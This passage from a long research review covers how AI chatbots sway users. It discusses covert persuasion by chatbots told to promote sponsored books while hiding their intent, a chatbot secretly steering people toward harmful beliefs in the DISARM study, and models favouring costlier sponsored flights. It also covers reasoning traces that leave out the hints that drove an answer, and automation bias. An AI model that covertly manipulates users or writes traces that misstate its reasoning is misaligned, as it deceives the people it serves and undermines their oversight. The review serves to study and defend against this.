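A developer therefore can't assume that a model with few manipulative tactics has little influence, or that removing the tactics would remove the influence. A high count also doesn't prove that the model changed anyone's mind. But the finding doesn't show that tactics are ineffective. In the health studies, the instruction to manipulate raised the share of people who switched sides from 41% to 55%. Akbulut and colleagues counted tactics in real conversations only when the topic was policy, so nobody knows how often the model used them in the health conversations.

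The count may also be too crude to predict much. The language model that did the counting was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on hard ones, and such errors can hide a real link. The list also leaves out selective information. A model with a covert goal can hardly avoid selecting what it tells people, and the Levers experiments suggest that a stream of factual claims persuades people very effectively. Such a model could score zero for propensity and still give people a badly one-sided picture.

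Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must involve appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made. The ban applies only if that decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, so a regulator needs evidence that the techniques work as well as a list of them.

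All nine studies tested one model in an artificial setting, and King cautions that its behaviour there may not predict how it behaves in ordinary use. Google DeepMind was also testing its own company's product, though it has published the materials others would need to repeat the work.

### Advertising in chatbots

A company that wants its chatbot to favour some answers over others often has a commercial reason. OpenAI launched advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August they were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that the advertisements were in 89 countries and had attracted more than 100,000 advertisers. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83 countries, and reports 20,000 advertisers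 as of late August. A newer format, introduced in OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), shows product pictures with a "Learn more" button, for example while the user waits for ChatGPT to generate an image.

Google shows advertisements in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that in October the company extended them to ten more countries and, in the US, to answers to follow-up questions. *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026) describes a single answer with four sponsored placements. *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* (Adegbola, 2026) reports that Google is also preparing to put advertisements in its Gemini app and to use people's conversations to work out when they might want to buy something.

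Both companies promise to label their advertisements, and OpenAI also promises in its advertising principles that advertisers won't influence ChatGPT's answers. A labelled advertisement beside an independent answer doesn't hide its aim. The experiments mostly test answers that promote products themselves instead.

#### A chatbot that sells books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue of real titles. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so anyone who chose at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used a search engine and others used a chatbot running on one of five recent models.

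| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, without labels and told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

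The paper's headline comparison, 61.2% against 22.4%, is between groups that differed both in the interface and in whether anything argued for the sponsored books. The second row separates these two effects. Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made no clear difference when the chatbot described the books neutrally, and ranking had little effect in either interface. Instructing the chatbot to persuade added 34 percentage points. The five models, each from a different developer, did not differ significantly.

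The chatbot sold fewer sponsored books when it hid its intent than when it promoted them with open enthusiasm. Velez and colleagues similarly found that covert political argument was far weaker than open argument. But the discreet chatbot still sold twice as many sponsored books as expected by chance, and hardly anyone could tell which books it was promoting.

Participants first said whether they had noticed any bias, and those who had then named the products they thought the system favoured. The detection score is the share of the named products that were sponsored, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias. With the persuasive chatbot, only 22% noticed any bias, but their guesses were 80% right, so the difficulty was evidently in becoming suspicious at all. The score of 35% in the labelled group is hard to take literally, because the labels told people which books were sponsored. Some may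 not have considered an openly labelled promotion to be "bias".

Sales of sponsored books were only 5.7 points lower with the labels and the warning together, a difference that could be due to chance. This doesn't show that labels are useless, because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so these were on average no worse than the others. A reader who saw the label and still liked the sound of the book had little reason to avoid it. Real advertisers may pay most to promote products that people wouldn't otherwise choose.

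Participants could also exchange their book for a dollar. Roughly two-thirds did, with no clear difference between the groups, so the experiment concerns choices that most people didn't value very highly. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three groups with a persuasive chatbot and by about one point in the search group. A few people seem to have minded the influence once they knew about it, but most stood by their choice.

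#### Detecting and avoiding sponsored answers

In an earlier experiment with 179 people, reported in *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked personalised product advertisements into its answers. Here too, participants had trouble noticing the advertisements. They rated the answers more highly when the advertisements had no label, so a company that tracked only satisfaction ratings would have a reason to leave the labels off. When participants learned about the advertisements, they called them manipulative and intrusive.

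Users can protect themselves to some extent. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) follows up a test of 23 models in which most recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when their operator gently encouraged it. A short added request from the user greatly reduced such recommendations. The most effective wording cut them by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. Asking for a table of the options, as in the paper's title, makes it harder for a model to leave out the cheaper flight. But users have to think of asking, and Salvi and colleagues' results suggest that most people wouldn't suspect anything.

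### Biased writing suggestions

AI systems can also influence people through the text they suggest as people write. Many email programs and word processors suggest how a sentence might continue, and the writer accepts the suggestion with a keystroke. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of suggestions that favour one side. They asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one answer.

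Independent readers judged that people who wrote with a biased assistant argued for its position more often. A survey afterwards, without the assistant's suggestions, found that the writers' own opinions had also shifted towards that position. Laziness could explain the change in their writing, since accepting a ready-made phrase is easier than composing one, but not the change in their survey answers.

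Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues extended this to other contested issues in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, using two experiments with 2,582 people. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants noticed neither the bias in the suggestions nor its effect on them. Reading similar material as ordinary text had a weaker effect than receiving suggestions while writing, so the influence doesn't come only from seeing one side's arguments. One plausible explanation is that people treat a sentence they have just written, even with help, as their own view.

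Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the AI's bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift in attitudes. A general warning beforehand leaves writers to work out which phrases are slanted while they are trying to finish a paragraph. If they are told afterwards, the opinion may already feel like their own. Neither experiment shows how long the new attitudes last, which matters for a tool that people might use every day.

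### DISARM: exposing the tactics during a chat

A more specific warning may do better. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built an interface called DISARM that points out manipulation during a conversation. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warns that the chatbot could be manipulative and names the kind of pressure in the latest message. From then on, a small tag appears under every reply that uses a manipulative tactic. Clicking on the reply highlights the relevant phrase and explains how it may be influencing the reader and what hidden aim it may serve. A summary of the whole conversation is available in the corner of the screen.

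The researchers tested DISARM in an experiment with 488 Americans who sought advice on a topic such as managing their money. The chatbot, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, secretly tried to move them towards a harmful belief. About half had DISARM and the rest had an ordinary chat window.

| | Ordinary chat | With DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the harmful belief (0–100 scale) | 15.3 | 3.3 |
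| Trust in the chatbot's good intentions (1–7) | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| How biased the advice seemed (1–7) | 4.30 | 5.55 |

DISARM reduced the shift in belief by 12 points, or 78%. It lowered ratings of the chatbot's ethics and reliability more than ratings of its ability, which makes sense because a manipulative adviser may be very capable. People with DISARM were also less inclined to act on the advice. The remaining shift of 3.3 points may partly come from the three replies they read before the first notice.

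The shift of 15.3 points without DISARM is probably larger than usual, because Smith and colleagues picked topics that had shown large effects in an earlier study and directed each participant towards topics they had no strong opinion on.

People who could see DISARM's tags rarely challenged the chatbot's motives. They did so in only 4.6% of their 1,927 messages, while 40.5% went along with the conversation and 28.4% argued with the content of the advice. Everyone had to send at least seven messages, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done the most sensible thing and left.

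DISARM may have worked better than the other warnings because it is more precise, identifying both the phrase and the aim, but the experiments also differed in other ways. DISARM's users learned that the advice could harm them, while Salvi and colleagues' readers learned only that someone had sponsored a good book. Smith and colleagues also tested all of DISARM's features together, so the opening notice might account for most of the effect. Including a group that saw only that notice would have shown whether it did.

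The experiment also did not include an honest chatbot, so a tool that made people distrust all advice, as a general warning label can, would have produced the same fall in belief change. To find out whether DISARM helps people tell good advice from bad, researchers would also have to test it with users of an honest adviser and include some false alarms.

The most serious obstacle to using DISARM outside a laboratory is that its labels came from the chatbot itself. The researchers had the chatbot write down its intended tactic and hidden aim before each reply, and DISARM showed this plan to the user. When they tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two of the researchers agreed only moderately on the tactics in 100 replies, and an automatic classifier hardly agreed with either of them. An independent browser extension would have only the text to work from. The chatbot's operator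 could read the system prompt and might be able to make the model record its plans, but an operator with a hidden aim has little reason to reveal it.

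## How explanations and displayed reasoning affect trust in wrong answers

DISARM explained a chatbot's tactics to the person the chatbot was trying to influence. More often, users see an explanation of the chatbot's answer. This may be a justification added afterwards or a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that a model writes before it answers. Either could help people catch mistakes or make them more comfortable with a wrong answer.

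Suppose the traveller's chatbot had justified its answer by saying that power banks are ordinary electronics, which can go in checked bags. That might have saved her power bank, because she may know that it is mostly a lithium battery and so have spotted the poor reasoning, whereas a bare "yes" gave her nothing to object to. But the explanation might also have reassured her. People who can explain an answer usually know more than people who can't, so it is sensible to treat an explanation as a sign of competence, at least when it comes from a human.

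In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes three qualities of explanations. An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, *plausible* if it makes sense to the reader, and *useful* if it helps the reader reach a goal, such as a correct decision. The reason about ordinary electronics is plausible, but it would have steered a traveller who believed it towards the wrong decision.

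Experiments from before the spread of chatbots seem to conflict on whether explanations help people judge an AI's answers. Bansal and colleagues, in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations whether or not they were correct. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), the explanations also improved performance no more than displaying the system's confidence did. Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), found that people check an AI's work when checking takes little enough effort. The two results are compatible if explanations differ in how easy they are to check. People can check a route drawn through a maze much faster than they can find one, by seeing whether it crosses a wall, but they have no such test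 for a paragraph about why a film review sounds positive.

### Why a trace may not describe how the model reached its answer

A language model writes its reasoning trace one word or part of a word at a time, then writes the answer with the trace as part of its input, so the trace can influence the answer. But the model produces each word through a large internal computation, and the text doesn't necessarily include what mattered most in that computation.

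Researchers test this by adding something to the question that pushes the model towards a particular answer, then checking whether the trace mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises the results. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that such additions swayed models' answers, and that the models then gave other reasons for them. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models which relied on a planted hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. If the traveller writes that power banks surely go in the suitcase, and the model agrees because she said so, its trace may discuss electronics at length without mentioning her remark.

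The steps can also be wrong when the answer is right. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports experiments on school mathematics in which every step could be verified. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of a model's correct answers came with an invalid trace (the written steps). Models trained on traces with some words shuffled were almost as accurate, although none of the traces they wrote passed verification. The paper acknowledges that these models may still have done useful reasoning internally. But a reader who judged their answers by the written steps would have rejected many correct ones.

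How much faithfulness matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A valid proof establishes its theorem even if the mathematician first guessed the result. Similarly, an unfaithful argument that cites the airline's own page is enough if the traveller only wants to know whether the rule is correct. But she needs a faithful account to learn whether a commission influenced the recommendation, and the experiments with hints give her little reason to expect one.

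### One answer with five kinds of support

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how well people judge an AI's answers when they can't easily solve the problem themselves. High school graduates each saw eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants had to say whether each answer was correct, and they earned a bonus of 25 cents for each correct judgement.

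The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five versions:

- the answer alone
- the answer with the model's full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace, similar to what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users
- the answer with an argument, written afterwards by another model, that it was correct
- the answer with arguments both for and against it

| Version | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
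|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points |

Discrimination is the gap between the two acceptance rates. Even the best groups judged only about 60% of the answers correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

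In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the trace accepted right answers 15 percentage points more often than people who saw the answer alone, and accepted wrong answers equally often, so the trace was, if anything, informative. Yet Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", because they say both increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. That description fits the one-sided argument a little better, since it raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4 points, but it raised acceptance of right answers by 14.

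The paper also introduces *false trust*, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The trace group accepted 129 answers, of which 54 (41.9%) were wrong. The group that saw only the answer had the highest false trust of the five groups, at 47.3%. Palod and colleagues reasonably attribute this to people's inability to tell right answers from wrong ones without an explanation, but the result contradicts their statement that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust.

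The researchers compared every group with the one that saw arguments on both sides, so none of their significance tests shows whether the trace worked better than the answer alone. A rough calculation that treats every judgement as independent puts the trace's advantage in discrimination at 15 points, plus or minus 19, so the advantage could be large or nonexistent. The trace group's results don't support Horkheimer's fear that the look of reasoning wins assent regardless of truth, but the sample is too small to refute it.

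#### When a trace seemed helpful

After each judgement, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The published percentages for the trace group are detailed enough to work out the underlying counts:

| The trace seemed | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 |
| Unhelpful | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 |

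People who felt that they understood the reasoning accepted nearly every answer, including 84% of the wrong ones, compared with only 22% of the wrong ones when they didn't feel this. The feeling was a poor guide to whether an answer was right, since 62% of the reasoning traces behind right answers seemed helpful, as did 51% of those behind wrong answers.

Accepting an answer may also have inclined people to say that the reasoning made sense, since they rated the trace after judging the answer. Even so, a company that asked its users which explanations they found helpful would mostly learn which ones they had believed. The one-sided argument had the best ratings in the experiment, rated helpful in 83% of responses, and also the highest acceptance of wrong answers.

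#### Arguments on both sides

Palod and colleagues recommend showing people the case against an answer as well as the case for it. They describe this as the only version that improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but showing the full reasoning trace improved it just as much. The difference is that people who saw both sides were less willing to accept any answer.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the adviser is right. Half of the answers in the experiment were wrong, far more than most people would tolerate. Suppose instead that 90 out of 100 answers were right, and that people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment. Readers of the trace would then judge 72 answers correctly, and readers of both sides only 66. The second group would reject six or seven more right answers to avoid less than one wrong one. That could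 be worthwhile for a drug dose, where a mistake can be dangerous, but hardly for a film recommendation.

The one-sided argument raised the odds of accepting a wrong answer by about 70% (p = 0.017), which gives some statistical support for the two-sided version. People who saw both sides also made more correct judgements than people who saw only the answer (p = 0.032), but a simpler comparison in the same paper found a gap of 7 points with a margin of error that includes zero.

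The arguments against an answer may not tell readers much about that particular answer, because the model had to write some every time, even when the answer was right. In an example that Palod and colleagues reproduce, the model lists mistakes that someone *could* make in solving an integral, such as getting −1 where the correct value is 1. A reader who can't do the integral can't tell whether the answer contains that mistake. The list may work mainly as a general reminder that the answer might be wrong, like a warning label.

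### More persuasive wording

If explanations win people over by how they sound, more persuasive ones should win over more people. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 participants. Each made 20 predictions about either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. They saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some participants saw no explanation, while others saw one in neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive wording. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

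Explanations affected how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03), but only the neutral wording clearly increased it. The effect weakened as the wording grew more persuasive, perhaps because the extreme version sounded like a sales pitch. People who read that version also took much longer to decide.

Accuracy did not change detectably (p = 0.44). People can follow a usually correct adviser more often without becoming more accurate if explanations raise acceptance of wrong predictions more than acceptance of right ones. For example, if an adviser is right 70% of the time, and an explanation raises acceptance of its right predictions by 3 points and of its wrong ones by 7, people gain 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 correct decisions per hundred and lose 0.3 × 7 = 2.1. Marusich and colleagues found something like this in an exploratory analysis, where acceptance of wrong predictions rose as much as acceptance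 of right ones, and in some cases more.

Horkheimer's view predicts this pattern, but the task itself made it likely. The explanations mostly had to use facts that participants could already see in the table. If a student works hard and has never failed a class, it is reasonable to predict a pass, even if that student went on to fail. In such a case, the explanation contains no error that could alert a reader to the wrong prediction.

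Marusich and colleagues' explanations were also written in good faith, to support whatever the model had predicted. Danry and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive explanations led people to change their beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. Deceptive explanations may be more persuasive because they aren't limited to true reasons. Ordinary explanations can also leave people too confident. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people who read a model's default explanations overestimated its accuracy.

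### Confident tone and missing steps

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice flaws in a model's reasoning when asked directly. They used 400 everyday moral scenarios, each with a picture and a short text. A model judged whether the behaviour in each was acceptable and gave its reasons step by step. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and planted one flaw in the rest by removing a necessary step, introducing a contradiction or adding an invented detail.

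They also varied the tone by swapping a few words, using terms such as "perhaps" and "might" in a hedged version and "definitely" and "it is evident that" in a confident one. Each of 800 participants read one explanation and said whether it contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system.

| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Trust (1–7) |
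|---|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Confident wording made people less likely to report an error. They reported one in 50.4% of cases when the tone was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Their trust in the system and agreement with the verdict stayed about the same, so measuring trust alone would have missed the effect.

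The size of the effect on real errors is uncertain. Participants reported an error in 58% of the flawed explanations on average, which is more than any of the three figures for tone, so those figures must include the sound explanations too. Some of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement. But Park and colleagues say the effect was strongest for missing steps, and a fall in false alarms wouldn't explain that.

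Average trust was 1.99 among people who noticed a flaw in the reasoning, compared with 3.12 among people who read flawed reasoning and noticed nothing. The second group trusted the system almost as much as people whose explanation had no flaw. The two groups weren't randomly assigned, and people who already disagreed with the verdict may have looked harder for mistakes.

Missing steps are the most worrying flaw because they were the hardest for people to spot and the most common error when Park and colleagues examined unaltered reasoning from six current models. Readers can see a contradiction on the page, but they can find a missing step only if they know what should be there. Some participants may also have thought, perhaps sometimes correctly, that the step was too obvious to state.

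Having another AI check the reasoning is of limited help. The same six models found only 30% to 68% of the missing steps. Telling the checker to look specifically for missing steps raised the detection rate to 90%, but it then wrongly flagged half of the sound explanations.

### Explaining why a model is unsure

Instead of arguing for its answer, a system could tell people what makes it doubtful. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, developed a method for this. A model reads a claim and two pieces of evidence, then assigns a probability to each of three verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. The method measures the model's uncertainty as the entropy of these probabilities:

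u = −Σ P(y) ln P(y)

The sum runs over the three verdicts *y*. If the model gives one verdict a probability of 98% and the others 1% each, *u* is about 0.11. If it gives all three the same probability, *u* is about 1.10, the maximum. The method then finds the passages that seem to matter most to the verdict, labels them as agreeing or conflicting, and has the model explain its uncertainty by referring to them.

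Human raters found these explanations more helpful and informative than ones from a model that had simply been told to mention conflicting evidence. But the explanations were only slightly faithful. Sun and colleagues inserted random words into the input and checked whether the explanations tended to mention the words that had changed the model's uncertainty most. The correlation was about 0.10 at best. For the ordinary explanations it was below zero, so they mentioned influential words slightly less often than unimportant ones.

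In *Show me the evidence*, the same group (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether such explanations improve people's decisions. The 208 participants evaluated eight claims that an AI had fact-checked, half of them wrongly. For each claim, they could use the AI's verdict or call for more research. Everyone saw the AI's certainty as a percentage and could open the two documents behind the verdict with a click.

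| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39 points |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 37 points |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37 points |

People who read about the AI's uncertainty used the fewest of its wrong verdicts but also the fewest of its right ones, and the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. Some found the explanations contradictory and confusing. An explanation of why the evidence is mixed is bound to be harder to read than one that argues for a conclusion.

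So people liked the explanations, but the explanations did not clearly improve their decisions. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports the same result from an experiment with 80 people and mathematical word problems. Participants found a more readable version of the reasoning more useful and easier to use, but it did not significantly change how accurately they judged the reasoning.

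### When checking is cheaper than solving

Discrimination was much higher in the fact-checking experiment than in the one with exam problems, even for people who got no explanation. A likely reason is that the fact-checkers could look at the evidence. Most adults can read two short documents in a few minutes, but finding the mistake in a page of integration may take as much skill as solving the problem. The tasks also differed in many other ways, and asking for more research is an easier choice than declaring an answer wrong.

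The effort of checking an answer strongly affects whether the check is worthwhile. Suppose the traveller thinks there is a 10% chance that the chatbot is wrong about her power bank. She expects a check to catch four errors in five, and losing the power bank would cause her an hour's trouble. Checking would then save her an average of 0.10 × 0.8 × 60 minutes, or 4.8 minutes, of trouble, so she should look up the rule if doing so takes three minutes.

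Now the chatbot adds a fluent explanation, and she lowers her estimate of the chance of error to 4%. Checking is now worth only 1.9 minutes of her time, so she skips it, although the answer is no more likely to be right. If the chatbot had shown her the airline's rule instead, she could have checked the answer in twenty seconds, which would be worth doing at either estimate. An explanation can make checking easier but also make it seem less necessary, and it protects people from wrong answers only if the first effect is larger.

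People can be very good at checking displayed reasoning when each step is within their abilities. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, gave 50 people solutions to fairly simple problems, including school arithmetic and logic puzzles, in six formats. Some solutions contained one planted error. With a plain step-by-step trace, participants identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, which used much harder problems, participants who read traces rejected only 46% of the wrong answers. Difficulty may not explain the whole gap, because a planted error in a short solution is probably also easier to spot than a model's own mistake in a long one.

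Participants in Lim and colleagues' experiment most liked solutions that set out a plan and then carried it out, a format that makes a solution look well organised but doesn't make its arithmetic easier to check. With that format, they found the faulty step only 57.1% of the time. They also saw errors in 19.2% of the correct solutions, compared with 7.7% for the plain trace. These percentages come from very few cases, and the false alarm rates are consistent with 5 out of 26 and 2 out of 26. The difference in finding real errors is harder to attribute to chance.

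Fok and Weld (2024), cited by Lim and colleagues, argue that explanations help only when they let people verify the answer. That seems broadly right, but perhaps a little too strict. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who said they couldn't solve a problem judged 47% of the answers correctly when they saw the answer alone and 59% when they also saw the trace. If that difference is real, the trace helped them without letting them verify the answer. They may have noticed hesitation or reversals in the trace, for instance.

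For factual questions, the easiest check is usually to look at the source, but people often don't when it takes extra effort. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025) in which a chatbot's answers came with links. Participants clicked on one or more of them only 22% to 28% of the time. In Warren and colleagues' own experiment, where the documents opened beside the claim, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. This share was 83% among participants who saw no explanation from the AI, but 55% to 57% in the two groups that saw one. The explanation seems to have replaced some of the reading. It did no clear harm here, since all three groups judged the claims about equally well, but these explanations summarized real documents and had been edited for quality by the researchers.

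A document beside the answer lets people check whether the two agree, but not whether the document is true or what the system left out when it chose that one. Warren and colleagues had deliberately removed the names of the sources, and participants looked for other signs of reliability, with many settling on statistics. One wrote that if the evidence had numbers "from respectable sources" they would usually side with the AI, although nothing on the screen showed where the numbers came from.

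## Why users defer to AI answers, and what reduces it

Users defer to an AI when they adopt its answer instead of forming their own judgement. Psychologists were studying deference long before chatbots existed. People often accept AI answers that come with no explanation, and an explanation can reassure those who might otherwise have checked the answer.

### Automation bias and uneven trust in algorithms

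In the 1990s, researchers studying automated aids, such as those in aircraft cockpits, introduced the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow a machine against other evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the two kinds of error it causes: errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the aid did not flag. The traveller made an error of commission when she packed her power bank in the suitcase. She would have made an error of omission if the chatbot's packing list had left out her passport and she had gone without it. People can also underuse a good aid, often because it has given too many false alarms.

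Later findings about trust in algorithms seem to conflict. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, while Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. Both can be true if people start out trusting an algorithm and stop when they see it fail. But chatbot users often don't notice when an answer is wrong. For example, a traveller who gets a wrong answer about what she can pack may never find out unless someone at the airport opens her suitcase.

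People usually give human advice too little weight. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) cites research finding that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view, even when moving halfway would be more accurate.

### Shaw and Nave's three experiments

The best-known experiments on deference to chatbots are in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They used seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the most famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. If it cost ten, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

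Each puzzle came with a chat window running GPT-4o, which participants could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give the correct answer to about half the puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short justification. The experiments had 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials (one person answering one puzzle), including a small extra online sample.

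In the first experiment, 359 people solved puzzles in a laboratory. Those without an assistant got 45.8% right. Those with one got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct, a rise of 25 points, and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, a fall of 14 points (reported as 15 in the abstract). Averaged over both kinds of puzzle, people with the assistant got about 51% right, slightly more than people working alone, even though it was wrong half the time.

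The assistant also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%. Participants gave one rating for all seven puzzles, so this result doesn't show whether their confidence differed after good and bad advice. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after every puzzle. Confidence was again higher when the assistant was available (82%) than when it wasn't (78%), and it was about the same whether the assistant was right or wrong.

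In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the assistant, the time limit cut accuracy from 47% to 33%. Under the same limit, people who used the assistant at least twice got 71% right when it was correct and 12% when it was wrong.

#### What the 73% and the 80% measure

Some published summaries report that people followed 73% of the wrong advice, and others report about 80%. Both figures count only the trials in which a participant opened the chat and the assistant was wrong. The higher figure, 79.8%, comes from the first experiment alone, as Shaw explains in Dolan (2026), *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*. The lower figure, 73.2%, pools all three experiments, including participants who had money at stake and followed wrong advice less often.

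Both figures exclude trials in which people didn't open the chat. In the first experiment, people opened it in only 52.8% of the trials in which the assistant was set to be wrong. They followed the wrong answer in 79.8% of those they opened, which is about 42% of all the trials in which it was set to be wrong (0.528 × 0.798).

The assistant didn't cause all the mistakes people made when they accepted its wrong answers. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all trials. If it had no effect when the chat stayed closed, it must have lowered accuracy by about 27 points (14.3/0.528) in the 52.8% of trials where people opened the chat. So only about a third of the wrong answers people accepted replaced a right answer they would otherwise have given. In the other cases, they would probably have got the puzzle wrong anyway.

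#### Pay and feedback

In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, while the others rejected 20%. The table gives acceptance rates for all three experiments, counting only trials in which people opened the chat.

| Experiment | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Discrimination |
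|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 points |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 points |
| Second, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 points |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| Third, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

People who received pay and feedback also followed right advice slightly more often, so they hadn't just become more suspicious of the assistant. Without the assistant, they solved 64% of the puzzles, compared with 42% for the others. Much of the improvement may come from thinking harder about the puzzle, since someone who has worked out that the ball costs five cents can see that "ten cents" is wrong. Wrong advice still lowered the paid group's accuracy from 64% to 46%, a larger drop than the other group's, from 42% to 31%. The experiment can't separate the effects of pay and feedback because the same people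 received both.

### Does "surrender" describe what people did?

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem while staying in charge of the rest. Nave adds in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) that the person adopts the AI's decision "without recognizing the transfer has occurred".

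The experiments recorded people's answers but not how closely they examined the advice. Shaw and Nave classify every accepted wrong answer as surrender, so a participant who thought for a minute, reached the wrong answer alone and then saw the chatbot give the same answer would count as having surrendered. People with more trust in AI did follow wrong advice more often, and people who scored higher on a reasoning test followed it less, but both findings fit other explanations equally well.

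One possible reason users defer to AI answers is that the stakes are low. Marcoccia and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI model that almost always got these details wrong. In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people with it. Across the experiments without money at stake, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%.

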